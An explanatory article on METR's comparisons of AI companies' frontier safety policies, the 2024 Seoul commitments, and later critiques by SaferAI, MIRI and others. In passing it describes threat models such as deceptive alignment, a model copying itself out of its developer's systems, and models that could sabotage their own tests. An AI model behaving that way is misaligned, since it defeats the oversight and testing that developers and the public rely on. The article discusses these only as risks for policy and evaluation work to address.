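# METR's comparisons of AI companies' frontier safety policies

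## The Seoul commitments and the policies they called for (2023 to May 2024)

A frontier safety policy is a document an AI company writes to explain how it will test its most capable models for severe risks, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and what it will do if the tests find such risks. METR, a nonprofit that studies advanced AI systems, has published comparisons of these policies since August 2024. The most recent, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), checks twelve policies for nine components and quotes the relevant passages company by company.

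Comparison is useful because the companies follow no common standard. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, point out that there is no agreed acceptable level of risk, so each developer decides for itself. Someone who reads only one policy cannot tell whether a gap in it, such as no promise to stop training a dangerous model, is normal for the industry or specific to that company. Alaga and colleagues also wanted to help regulators, who may one day have to judge such policies and would benefit from practice, and the public, who need some check on companies that overstate the quality of their policies. In *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, its index of published policies, METR states a modest hope for more "dialogue, comparison, and critique" and warns that a listing is not an endorsement.

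### METR and the responsible scaling idea

METR proposed frontier safety policies before it began comparing them. It started as ARC Evals, a team within the Alignment Research Center. In September 2023 it announced that it would become a separate organisation, and it took its present name that December. METR published its proposal in a post, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, on 26 September 2023. Under a responsible scaling policy, a developer states in advance how capable a model it can safely handle with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to keep releasing models or making them more capable.

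METR wanted a good policy to cover five things. The developer should name the observations that would show a model to be too dangerous (limits), the safeguards needed (protections) and the tests that will give early warning (evaluation). It should say whether it is prepared to pause if a model passes the limits before better safeguards exist (response). It should also explain how outsiders can check that it is keeping its word and how it will avoid changing the policy in a rush (accountability). Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR frame the post, later summarized the scheme as "if-then commitments": if a model has capability X, the developer must have mitigations Y in place. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) traces the present policies to this thinking.

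These policies appealed to METR because people could support them without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. A company could keep building until tests showed a dangerous ability and its safeguards fell short, and then it would have to halt. This offered something both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought the worry was premature. It depended on the tests working, which METR admitted was uncertain. The science of such evaluations was very new, and nobody could promise tests that would catch the real warning signs without constant false alarms.

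Competition was another difficulty, because the policies might increase the danger if careful developers stopped while careless ones carried on. METR would therefore let a developer continue in some scenarios if it judged its rivals' progress unacceptably dangerous, had exhausted other remedies, including an intensive push for regulation, and told its staff, its board and state authorities that its work was no longer safe. This is a large exception, since the developer itself would judge when it applied.

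METR expected that voluntary promises would not be enough, and did not propose them as a substitute for regulation. It revised the passage on this point a month after publication because readers worried that the post would suggest otherwise. It saw the policies as practice for later rules on testing and restricting models, and hoped that third parties would compare and stress-test different companies' policies in the meantime. METR published its own comparison eleven months after the post.

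METR brings inside knowledge to its comparisons, but it also has an interest in the success of frontier safety policies. It relies mainly on donations and takes no funding from AI companies. It does accept free use of their models, and it has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, all of whose policies it compares.

### The basic concepts in one example

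Suppose a company trains a model that is unusually good with computer networks. Its safety staff worry that someone with little training could use the model to break into the control system of a city's waterworks. This path from the model's ability to severe harm is called a threat model. The staff then decide how capable the model would have to be for such an attack to become a real danger. That level is the capability threshold, and they set it at the point where an amateur can use the model to break into a faithful replica of a waterworks network.

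The version of a model meant for customers has learned to refuse hacking requests, so it would score zero on a hacking test regardless of its abilities. Testers therefore retrain a copy that does not refuse, give it hacking tools and let it make many attempts, a process called capability elicitation. Without it, a company would underestimate its model, and a determined user might later get around the refusals and find that the model can do more than the company thought.

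If the model crosses the threshold, the company needs to guard against misuse by its users and theft of the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Deployment mitigations address misuse: the model refuses harmful requests, a monitoring system scans conversations for signs of an attack, and only vetted security firms get the full version. But anyone who copies the weights can run the model on other machines without the monitoring and train the refusals away. For this reason, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), the first of the comparisons, notes that deployment mitigations work only while the developer keeps the weights secure.

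A halting condition applies when the protections are not ready. If the monitoring does not work yet, the company holds back the release. If it cannot protect the weights from theft, it also stops training, because each gain in ability would make a theft more harmful.

### The three policies that existed before Seoul

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy came first, taking effect on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's post. Anthropic (2023) wrote it in the spirit of a framework that Paul Christiano and ARC Evals were then developing. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modeled on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous biological materials. Level 1 includes chess programs and language models from 2018. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2, where a model shows early signs of dangerous knowledge but does not yet add much to the risk.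 A model reaches level 3 when it substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or when it has a 50% success rate on a set of tasks that test for early signs that it can replicate itself. Catastrophe here means damage on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, directly caused by the model.

Anthropic measured the added risk against what search engines and textbooks already offer. It excluded other companies' language models from that baseline so that one dangerous model could not be used to justify another. For level 3, it promised security strong enough that non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the model's weights. It also promised not to release a level 3 model until expert testers had tried hard to get it to help cause a catastrophe and failed. If its models' abilities advanced faster than these measures, the company would pause training or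 delay release. It left level 4 undefined but promised to write the tests for it before training any level 3 model, an approach it compared to "building the airplane while flying it". In its announcement, Anthropic said it hoped other laboratories would adopt the scheme and that competition would then raise safety standards.

OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework. The framework tracks four kinds of risk: large-scale cyberattacks, help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, persuasion, and autonomy, including the chance that a model escapes its programmers' control (Dawn, 2023). Each model is scored low, medium, high or critical in each category, before and after safeguards. OpenAI would release a model only if its score after safeguards was medium or below, but could continue developing one that scored high. In the weapons category, medium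 and high differ largely in whom the model can meaningfully help: existing experts at medium, and anyone with basic training, such as an introductory university biology course, at high.

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, the week before the Seoul summit. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) describes how the company identifies the main paths to severe harm in four domains (autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research), then determines the minimum capabilities a model would need to play a part in such harm. The company calls these Critical Capability Levels and promises to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to give notice before a model reaches one. Dragan and colleagues considered such risks beyond the reach of models at the time, and aimed to have the framework fully in operation by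 early 2025.

Google DeepMind's wording on halting, which METR later excerpted, is looser than Anthropic's because it makes a pause optional. If safeguards are not ready in time, the company would put deployment or development on hold "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

The British government had meanwhile taken up the idea, calling it responsible capability scaling, and its technology department had proposed seven practices for such policies. Anthropic welcomed this in *Responsible Capability Scaling* and wanted every frontier developer to adopt a policy. At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, a large part of the industry promised in writing to do so. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists sixteen signatories. Nine are American: OpenAI, Anthropic,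 Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others are Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu.ai from China.

Each company committed to publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which was held in Paris in February 2025. The thirteen companies that did not yet have a policy therefore had just under nine months to write one. The UK government added more organisations to its list on 7 February 2025, and the total has been twenty since then. According to METR's index, the four additions are 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia.

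The text has eight numbered paragraphs, and the first four carry most of the weight:

- Signatories assess the risks of their frontier models across the life cycle. They do so before every release, and before and during training "as appropriate".
- They set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless they adequately reduce it, and they monitor how close a model is to crossing one.
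- They explain how they will keep risks within those thresholds, for example by changing how a model behaves and by securing unreleased weights. (The word "unreleased" leaves room for companies that publish their weights for anyone to download.)
- They set out what they will do when a model reaches a threshold. They go on developing and deploying it only if they judge that the remaining risk stays below the threshold, and "in the extreme" they do not develop or deploy it at all.

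In the other four paragraphs, companies promise to keep improving their methods, to assign staff and resources to the work, and to report publicly on how they carry it out. They may withhold information if releasing it would increase risk or would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. Finally, they promise to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing the risks, so a company can comply by reporting that nobody outside takes part.

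The last of the four main promises is the strongest, and it depends entirely on where the thresholds lie. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors", including its home government where appropriate. It should explain how it chose them and give specific examples of situations where the risk would be intolerable. But it may define a threshold by a model's capabilities, the estimated risk, the safeguards in place, the setting in which people use the model, or another relevant factor, as long as it is possible to assess whether a model has crossed the threshold. Two companies can therefore both follow the text and measure their thresholds in different ways. At the same summit, 27 countries and the European Union said they intended to work on defining such thresholds too, which would in time have given companies something to measure themselves against.

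Companies also have some discretion over which models the commitments cover. The text applies to "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. That threshold rises whenever a better model appears, and nobody is appointed to decide which models meet it. A developer well behind the leaders could argue that none of its models qualifies. Signatories may also change their approach later if they publish their reasons.

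The commitments are voluntary, and the text contains no penalty for breaking them or provision for inspection. An earlier voluntary promise gave some grounds for doubting that companies would keep them. At the previous summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, four major developers had agreed to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. When Computer Weekly asked whether voluntary commitments were enough, the British government called the Seoul agreement "a historic first". Outsiders could check for themselves only whether a company had published a framework by the deadline and which of the promised elements were in it.

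## From three policies to twelve: METR's comparisons of August 2024 to March 2025

METR published the first version of its comparison on 29 August 2024, three months after the Seoul summit. It covered the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and mentioned a fourth, from the coding start-up Magic, only in a footnote. By March 2025 there were twelve policies, and METR was checking whether the nine newer ones had the same components as the first three.

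### How METR compares policies

The method hardly changed between versions. METR names a component, such as the security of model weights, defines it in a sentence or two, and explains why it matters, citing research. It then quotes the relevant parts of each policy in turn, with links and usually page numbers, mostly without comment.

This makes METR's reading easy to check against the companies' own words. But METR does not grade how strong the commitments are or investigate whether companies have kept them. In early 2025, for example, xAI planned to replace its draft policy within three months. METR quotes that plan as evidence that xAI intends to update its policy, and xAI would get the same credit if it missed the date.

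### August 2024: three policies and eight components

The first version had eight components: the threat models a policy covers (with their thresholds), model weight security, deployment mitigations, conditions for halting development and deployment, capability elicitation, evaluation timing, accountability, and policy updates. METR presented them as expanding on the Seoul commitments, and the excerpts show how much those commitments had left unspecified.

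Anthropic turned the promise to assess models before and during training "as appropriate" into a test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts both the computing power spent on training and improvements in algorithms. It added a test every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning. OpenAI would test after a twofold increase, and otherwise "as often as needed". METR wrote that all three companies required tests at regular intervals, but the OpenAI passage it quotes contains no interval.

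Google DeepMind described five levels of protection for model weights, from ordinary industry practice to a system in which people generally cannot access the weights. Anthropic instead defined its level 3 by the type of attacker. The company would keep out non-state thieves and make theft expensive even for a state.

Capability elicitation does not appear in the Seoul promises that METR quotes, but all three companies addressed it. OpenAI said it would test versions of a model that had no safeguards and were fine-tuned for a particular misuse. Anthropic promised to use techniques close to its best, but conceded that nobody could yet establish the upper limit of a model's capabilities. Google DeepMind wrote only that it was working to give its testers state-of-the-art techniques.

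The three companies shared four threat models: help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, autonomous replication, and automated AI research. In autonomous replication, a model copies itself to other servers and earns money to keep itself running. Automated AI research could advance AI faster than people can oversee it.

### November 2024: Anthropic's revision

Anthropic rewrote its policy in October 2024, and METR replaced the old excerpts the following month. Under the original policy, early signs of autonomous replication would have moved a model to AI Safety Level 3. The new policy treated such abilities as a "checkpoint", which would lead to more testing and faster preparation of safeguards but would not automatically trigger the stricter standard. Anthropic now believed that these abilities, at the original threshold, did not require Level 3 protection. It also lengthened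 the interval between routine tests from three months to six.

The halting condition became more detailed and more flexible. If Anthropic could not put the level 3 safeguards in place immediately, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance. If those measures were not enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights, though it expected to do so rarely. It would still pause the training of an equally capable model until that model's security met the standard.

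Anthropic's accountability commitments grew considerably between the two comparisons. In August 2024, METR could quote only one sentence from Anthropic on the subject, about the need for external audits at level 4. By March 2025, it could quote a commitment to a roughly annual outside review of whether the company had followed its procedures, and a channel for staff to report violations anonymously. METR did not judge whether the policy as a whole had become stronger or weaker.

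### METR's changing statement on biological risk

METR's description of the risk from biological weapons also changed. In August 2024 METR wrote, citing studies by OpenAI, Meta and the research organisation RAND, that current models could give detailed advice relevant to making a biological weapon but did not help substantially more than a search engine. In November METR reported that OpenAI had rated two new models, o1-preview and o1-mini, as "medium" risk because they could help experts plan how to produce known biological threats.

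By March 2025, METR had dropped the comparison with a search engine and added a quote from OpenAI's assessment of deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports. OpenAI considered the tool, without safeguards, "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. A model that could give such help would be "high" risk on OpenAI's scale, and the company could not release it without further safeguards. Within seven months, a threshold that had seemed remote had become one that OpenAI expected its models to reach soon, based on tests of its own products.

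### March 2025: twelve policies and nine elements

Eight more companies had published policies by March 2025: Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. METR added these to the original three, along with Magic's policy, which it now included in full, bringing the total to twelve.

METR renamed the first component "capability thresholds" and split the halting condition into one for deployment and one for development. Besides the risk of theft, it now gave another reason to stop development: some problems, such as a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims, can be found and corrected only during training.

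The table gives METR's nine elements and its counts as of March 2025, some of which it revised that December.

| Element | What METR looks for | Present in (of 12) | Absent from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of ability that would pose severe risk and require new protections | 9 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Model weight security | Measures to keep unauthorized people from getting the weights | 11 | Naver |
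| Deployment mitigations | Restrictions on access and model behavior that prevent misuse of dangerous abilities | 11 | Cohere |
| Conditions for halting deployment | A commitment to stop releasing models if dangerous abilities arrive before the protections do | 8 | Magic, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | A commitment to stop building the model in the same situation | 7 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia |
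| Capability elicitation | An intention to test models without underestimating them | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | A concrete schedule, for example before release, during training and after release | 9 | Meta, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Accountability | Internal and external oversight of how the company carries out the policy | 10 | xAI, Nvidia |
| Updates | An intention to revise the policy periodically, with a procedure for doing so | 12 | None |

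Together, the twelve policies have 84 of 108 possible marks, or 78%. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, G42 and Microsoft have all nine elements. Meta and Amazon each lack one, and Magic lacks two. Naver and xAI each have five, and Cohere and Nvidia each have three.

METR had drawn its list from the first three companies' policies, so those companies were bound to do well. Without them, the total is 57 of 81, or 70%. The list would also omit any useful practice that none of the three had adopted.

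The counts also cover only companies that had published a policy, not all twenty that had signed the Seoul commitments by then. METR lists six signatories that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. It also left out IBM, which had only summarized its existing governance practices, and Samsung, whose framework was for AI that runs on devices.

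Only seven of the twelve companies commit to stop building a dangerous model if their protections are not ready, and all twelve expect to change their policies. METR overstates these commitments in its conclusion, where it writes that the frameworks commit to halting development, deployment or both when protections fall short. According to its own table, Cohere, xAI and Nvidia have neither commitment.

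### How much one mark can cover

Two companies can get the same mark for very different promises. On weight security, Nvidia would at first limit access to the weights to essential staff and apply "rigorous security protocols". Anthropic lists the kinds of attackers it means to keep out, from criminal groups to its own employees, and plans audits and break-in tests by independent experts. Google DeepMind uses a scale from RAND to recommend a level of security for each capability threshold. For a model that could help with weapons, it recommends level 2, which should stop most opportunistic professional attackers. For one that could automate AI research, it recommends level 4, which should stop most operations by leading state-level hackers, but it adds that the whole industry would have to adopt that level.

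Testing schedules vary just as much. Naver aims to test every quarter, and sooner if performance rises sixfold. Microsoft makes a first assessment at least every six months. xAI intends to test future models before their public release. METR counts all three as having a schedule.

METR's credits for halting conditions are harder to justify. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, let the company forgo a pause only if other steps kept models from reaching a threshold without protections in place. By March 2025 the company wrote only that its response "may involve" a pause, yet METR still credits it with conditions for halting both deployment and development. The deployment credit is well supported, because Google DeepMind will not widely release a model that has reached a threshold until an internal governance body approves the argument that it is safe. The development credit has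 weaker support, since the quoted passage contains nothing firmer than "may".

Magic gets no mark for halting deployment, although it requires mitigations before wide release if its tests find dangerous abilities. In August 2024, METR itself described this as a commitment not to deploy frontier coding models without testing and mitigations. A difference of one or two marks between companies is therefore weak evidence of which has the stronger policy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the policies' content and was much less favorable. A company that adopted all its peers' leading practices would score 54%, three times the median.

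### Which dangers the policies cover

Biological weapons are the most widely covered risk. Every company except Cohere includes them in some form, often together with chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Most also cover cyberattacks. Anthropic had not yet set a threshold for cyberattacks. It wanted to investigate first, partly because the same abilities can help defenders.

The companies agree less on dangers that come from the AI itself. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Microsoft and Amazon cover automated AI research, while Meta considers it only as a possible way to increase a model's other abilities. Only Google DeepMind sets thresholds for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well under observation while secretly pursuing other goals. Naver and xAI list a broader "loss of control" risk, though xAI admitted that its plans for it were not fully developed. Autonomous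 replication was one of the four shared threat models in August 2024, but no longer by March 2025. OpenAI and Magic still listed it, but Anthropic had downgraded it and Google DeepMind's revised policy no longer had it as a separate category.

METR names four companies whose approach differs from the rest. Two of them, Cohere and Nvidia, emphasize risks in particular areas of use rather than only catastrophic risks. Cohere is mainly concerned with its business customers, and its list of risks includes insecure code and illegal discrimination. Nvidia lists large-scale discrimination alongside weapons and cyberattacks.

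The other two, Magic and xAI, rely heavily on benchmark scores. Magic uses coding ability as an early warning. Once a model scores above 50% on the programming test LiveCodeBench, the company must add a full set of dangerous-capability tests to its policy before it develops the model much further.

xAI's draft has numerical limits, but only as examples. One is 65% on WMDP-Bio, a test of hazardous biological knowledge on which GPT-4, a much older model, had scored 82.2%. xAI would consider its safeguards adequate only if its model Grok stayed within the final limits. A model could presumably do so by refusing to answer, so the limit would measure how well the safeguards work more than what the model can do. METR nevertheless counts it as a capability threshold.

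### One threshold in four policies

Companies set different thresholds even for the same danger. The table gives one threshold from each of four policies, as METR quoted them in March 2025. Three of the thresholds cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, while Meta's covers only chemical and biological weapons.

| Policy | Who gets help | To do what | Compared with what |
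|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 | People with a basic scientific or technical background | Obtain, produce or use such a weapon | Online resources as of 2023 |
| OpenAI, "high" | Experts, or anyone with basic training in the field | Experts: develop a new kind of threat. Others: create any such threat | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind, uplift 1 | Someone with few resources | Cause mass casualties, with help on scientific protocols that also have peaceful uses | Not stated |
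| Meta, outcome 1 | Small groups with low or moderate skill | Acquire known weapons of medium impact | Other means: the AI must "uniquely enable" the scenario |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta define the attacker mainly by skill, and Google DeepMind by resources. Anthropic's threshold clearly covers a wealthy amateur, because it assumes that the attacker has funding and up to a year to work. It is less clear that Google DeepMind's does. The thresholds also differ in the size of the harm. Google DeepMind's requires mass casualties, while Meta's threshold for less skilled groups starts at weapons of medium impact.

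The baseline may make the largest difference. Anthropic fixes its comparison at 2023, so its threshold does not change as AI improves, whereas Meta's test depends on what else is available. Suppose Meta trains a model that could guide a small group through the necessary laboratory work, but a competitor's public model can already do the same. Under a literal reading of Meta's policy, its model would not "uniquely" enable anything, so it would not meet the condition for stopping development. The competitor's model would be irrelevant under Anthropic's rule.

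OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't state their baselines for weapons. OpenAI's "low" rating, which METR quoted in August 2024, is for models about as useful as textbooks and search engines, which suggests a similar baseline for the higher ratings. Google DeepMind uses the AI tools of 2024 as the baseline for its more advanced cyberattack threshold. If it applied the same baseline to weapons, a model would have to provide more help than those tools to reach the threshold.

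These choices determine how much danger a company accepts before it must act. METR says frontier safety policies are meant to keep risk at "an acceptable level", but concedes in a footnote, as Alaga and colleagues had, that there is no consensus on what that level is. Its excerpts show that Anthropic and Meta would respond differently to the same model, but readers cannot tell from them which company has set its threshold too high.

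## How other assessors judged the same policies (2024 and 2025)

Researchers who cited METR's comparison mostly used it as a source of terms and facts. In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, Pistillo (2025) cites the 2024 version for the umbrella term "frontier safety policies" and for the policies' purpose of keeping risk at an acceptable level. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) cite METR's index for the list of companies that have published a policy. They class METR's comparison as work that describes practices without scoring them, and aim to add scores.

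### A rubric for grading policies

In September 2024, within weeks of METR's first comparison, Alaga and colleagues proposed a way to grade frontier safety policies. They credited METR with a crucial role in popularizing these policies. They also listed its comparison among recommendations for what a policy should contain, although METR had only described what three companies wrote.

Their own rubric has seven criteria in three groups:

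- **Effectiveness.** How likely is it that the policy, if the company follows it, would keep risk acceptable (credibility)? Does it allow for mistakes, for example through safety margins (robustness)?
- **Adherence.** Can the company do what it promises (feasibility)? Will its staff comply (compliance), and do they have the resources and independence to do so (empowerment)?
- **Assurance.** Can outsiders understand the commitments and the reasons for them (transparency)? Do third parties review the policy and how the company carries it out (external scrutiny)?

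Alaga and colleagues' rubric grades each criterion from A to F, based partly on whether the company's effort matches the stakes. A C means the effort falls just short. METR drew its list from existing practice, but a policy can earn a high grade for credibility even if it departs from that practice. Alaga and colleagues allow that the ideal policy might be to train no frontier models until someone can formally verify that they are safe.

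They suggest grading policies by survey, Delphi study or audit. A survey would preferably include more than 20 independent experts. In a Delphi study, experts grade a policy, discuss each other's reasons in a workshop and then revise their grades. In an audit, the graders see confidential documents and interview staff. The adherence criteria depend most on an audit, because a published policy contains little evidence of whether the safety team has enough money or can overrule the product team.

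Alaga and colleagues gave sample grades, including many Ds, Es and Fs, to five hypothetical policies. They did not grade any real policy, but Pistillo cites their paper as evidence that experts have given existing policies low grades. Alaga and colleagues also advised against a single overall grade, since a policy with an F for credibility and robustness would be bad even if it had an A for everything else.

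### SaferAI's scores

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, did calculate a single total. They scored the twelve policies as of October 2025, using 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total. Risk identification covers how a company looks for ways its models could cause a catastrophe. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and the thresholds that follow. Risk treatment covers its safeguards and how it checks that they work. Risk governance covers who decides, who can object and who audits.

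A criterion scores 0% if the policy does not mention it, 25% if the policy addresses it partially and with few details, 50% if the coverage is adequate but has important gaps, and 100% if the coverage meets the highest possible standard. One researcher scored the first three dimensions, another scored governance, and two colleagues reviewed the results.

| Company | Total | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance |
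|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 25% | 38% | 39% |
| G42 | 25% | 17% | 18% | 24% | 42% |
| Meta | 22% | 23% | 30% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 18% | 27% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 19% | 7% | 13% | 28% | 27% |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% | 16% | 23% | 22% |
| xAI | 17% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 19% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% |
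| Magic | 11% | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | 7% | 8% | 17% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% |

These figures come from the first edition. SaferAI revised the study in 2026 and changed "Companies" in the title to "Providers". The 54% mentioned earlier, for a company with all its peers' leading practices, comes from the revision. The first edition gave 52%, mainly because it used Meta's 30% as the ceiling for risk analysis, although the best scores on the individual criteria add up to 39%.

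No company states in numbers how much risk it is willing to impose on society. SaferAI gives the example of a less than 1% chance per year of causing more than $500 million in damage. Nine of the twelve score 0% for looking for risks that nobody has identified yet, and the other three score at most 10%. OpenAI promised in its first policy to search continuously for unknown categories of catastrophic risk, but dropped this from its 2025 version.

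Stelling and colleagues also found that vague commitments make the companies' decisions hard to predict. Even an outsider who knew every test result for a model might not know what the company would do next. When they discuss pausing development, most companies write that they "may" do something or will act "as appropriate". OpenAI leaves all final decisions to its leadership, including whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards.

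Google DeepMind and xAI made some of their commitments vaguer during 2025. In February, Google DeepMind wrote that it would keep updating its safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough to release, through adversarial testing. By September, it wrote only that it "may" update the safety case if it considered this necessary. It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". xAI had promised to notify law enforcement immediately, but later wrote only that it may do so. Neither company clearly explained the changes. Stelling and colleagues accept that a company may have learned that its first promises were badly designed, but without an explanation, outsiders cannot tell whether it was fixing those promises or backing away from them.

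### The same policies under both methods

A policy can have every element on METR's list and still score badly with SaferAI. Microsoft and G42 are useful for comparing the two assessments because METR's index shows no revision of either policy. In March 2025 both had all nine elements, but SaferAI gave Microsoft 19% and G42 25%. Nvidia had only three elements and scored 16%, three percentage points below Microsoft.

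Microsoft does worst on risk identification, and METR does not look for most of what that covers. Microsoft scored zero both for seeking unknown risks and for publishing models of how its AI could lead to harm. Nvidia gained points for other things METR does not count, such as regular safety drills and interviews with engineers about early warning signs.

The two methods also differ on elements that both cover. METR credits Microsoft and G42, but not Amazon or Nvidia, with a commitment to halt development. SaferAI gave all four the same 25% for their policy on pausing. Google DeepMind, which METR also credits with the commitment, got 10%. That score supports the doubt raised above about counting "may" as a commitment, although SaferAI was scoring a later version of the policy. Meta got the highest score, 75%, for writing that it will "stop development". Elsewhere in the study, Stelling and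 colleagues criticize the "uniquely enable" condition on that promise.

METR gives Amazon and xAI the same mark for the security of model weights. Amazon describes isolated networks, encryption and hardware security tokens for its staff. METR could quote only one sentence from xAI's draft, in which the company says it intends to have security good enough to keep a motivated non-state actor from stealing its model. SaferAI gave Amazon 74% for these measures, the highest score of all, and gave xAI's later policy 0%.

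METR credits Amazon with a testing schedule, while SaferAI gave it 0% for evaluation frequency, probably because they were looking for different things. METR accepts a schedule tied to events, such as a test before each release, but SaferAI seems to have wanted a stated interval. SaferAI gave 90% to Naver, which aims to test every quarter.

### How reliable the scores are

SaferAI's totals depend on its choice of weights. Multiplied together, the weights make a company's policy on pausing development count for about 3% of the total, less than the 5% for seeking unknown risks. If METR's nine elements counted equally, halting development would count for 11%. Removing the governance dimension would also change the ranking, moving OpenAI above Anthropic and G42 from third place to fifth. G42's high ranking calls for some caution in any case, because SaferAI helped write G42's policy.

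Small differences between companies' scores mean little, because two careful readings of the same policy can easily differ by one step on the scale. Between the two editions, SaferAI lowered Microsoft's score for internal audit from 75% to 50% and G42's from 50% to 25%, a single step each, with no sign that either policy had changed.

The standards SaferAI borrowed from older industries suit some criteria better than others. Banks and nuclear operators have had risk committees and internal auditors for a long time, and an AI company could copy them. But there is no established way yet to calculate the probability that a model will cause a catastrophe. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that companies may score low on governance because they haven't adopted known methods, and low on risk analysis because those methods don't exist yet.

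The largest limitation is that SaferAI, like METR, judges what companies write. xAI had committed in its policy to sharing its test results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. A company may also do more than it publishes. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, found an example when comparing company policies with the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can comply with the EU AI Act. It could not find a public safety framework for Z.ai, the Seoul signatory formerly known as Zhipu, but Z.ai has a written policy of notifying a regulator if a model exceeds its threshold for unacceptable risk. OpenAI, one of the two highest scorers, has no written requirement to notify anyone outside the company in that situation.

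The Institute grades companies' overall approach to safety in a separate publication, its AI Safety Index. The comparison with the Code of Practice has no grades, but it shows how little METR's accountability mark can require. Meta has the mark, although the Institute found no mention of an internal or external audit in Meta's policy and could not tell which leadership team makes the final decision on a release.

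### Objections to the policies themselves

Some critics focused less on ranking the policies than on whether they would work. *Scaling AI Safely*, a 2024 critique from the Federation of American Scientists that METR's index links to, examines the first versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies. It mainly criticizes their thresholds as underspecified. Anthropic's level 3 began where a model would "substantially increase" the risk of catastrophic misuse, and OpenAI's "high" rating for weapons depended on "meaningfully improved assistance". Reasonable people could disagree about whether a model meets either description, and because safeguards are expensive, a company has a motive to decide that its model doesn't meet them.

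The Federation of American Scientists also considers the safeguards too weak for the dangers they are meant to contain. OpenAI's "critical" level for autonomy included models that could copy themselves out of the company's systems despite its security. OpenAI promised to reduce the risk from such a model with safeguards, but by definition the model could already escape them. A more cautious company would not train a model that came close to this level. Anthropic's level 3 security would not prevent theft by a state, although states are among those most likely to want such a model.

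Even so, the Federation calls the policies "net-positive" and wants more companies to adopt them. It accepts that thresholds with too many numbers could reduce safety testing to box-ticking. It is more concerned about leaving safety to companies at all. Some risks come from many AI systems acting together, much as climate change comes from everyone's emissions, and no single company's policy can address them. It also says voluntary policies might make regulation seem less urgent.

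The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, judged the policies more harshly in April 2025. Its paper *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025) covers the policies of five companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. METR had given those four companies 35 of 36 possible marks the month before. MIRI nevertheless concluded that the policies fall below the basic standard of risk assessment in mature fields, where the worst case is far milder than human extinction and the system being tested cannot sabotage the test.

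MIRI and SaferAI both judge the policies by the standards of older industries. SaferAI treats the lack of methods for measuring risk as part of the reason for a low score, while MIRI treats it as a reason to doubt that companies can justify building the models at all. METR's table cannot settle the disagreement, because a company gets the mark for capability thresholds whether or not anyone knows how to measure the risk at those thresholds.

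METR warns that listing a policy does not mean endorsing it, which answers the charge that it vouches for weak policies by including them. It likewise describes the example policies it has written for companies as illustrative, not as recommendations. METR also describes the Federation's two main objections where it links to the article, so it is not hiding them.

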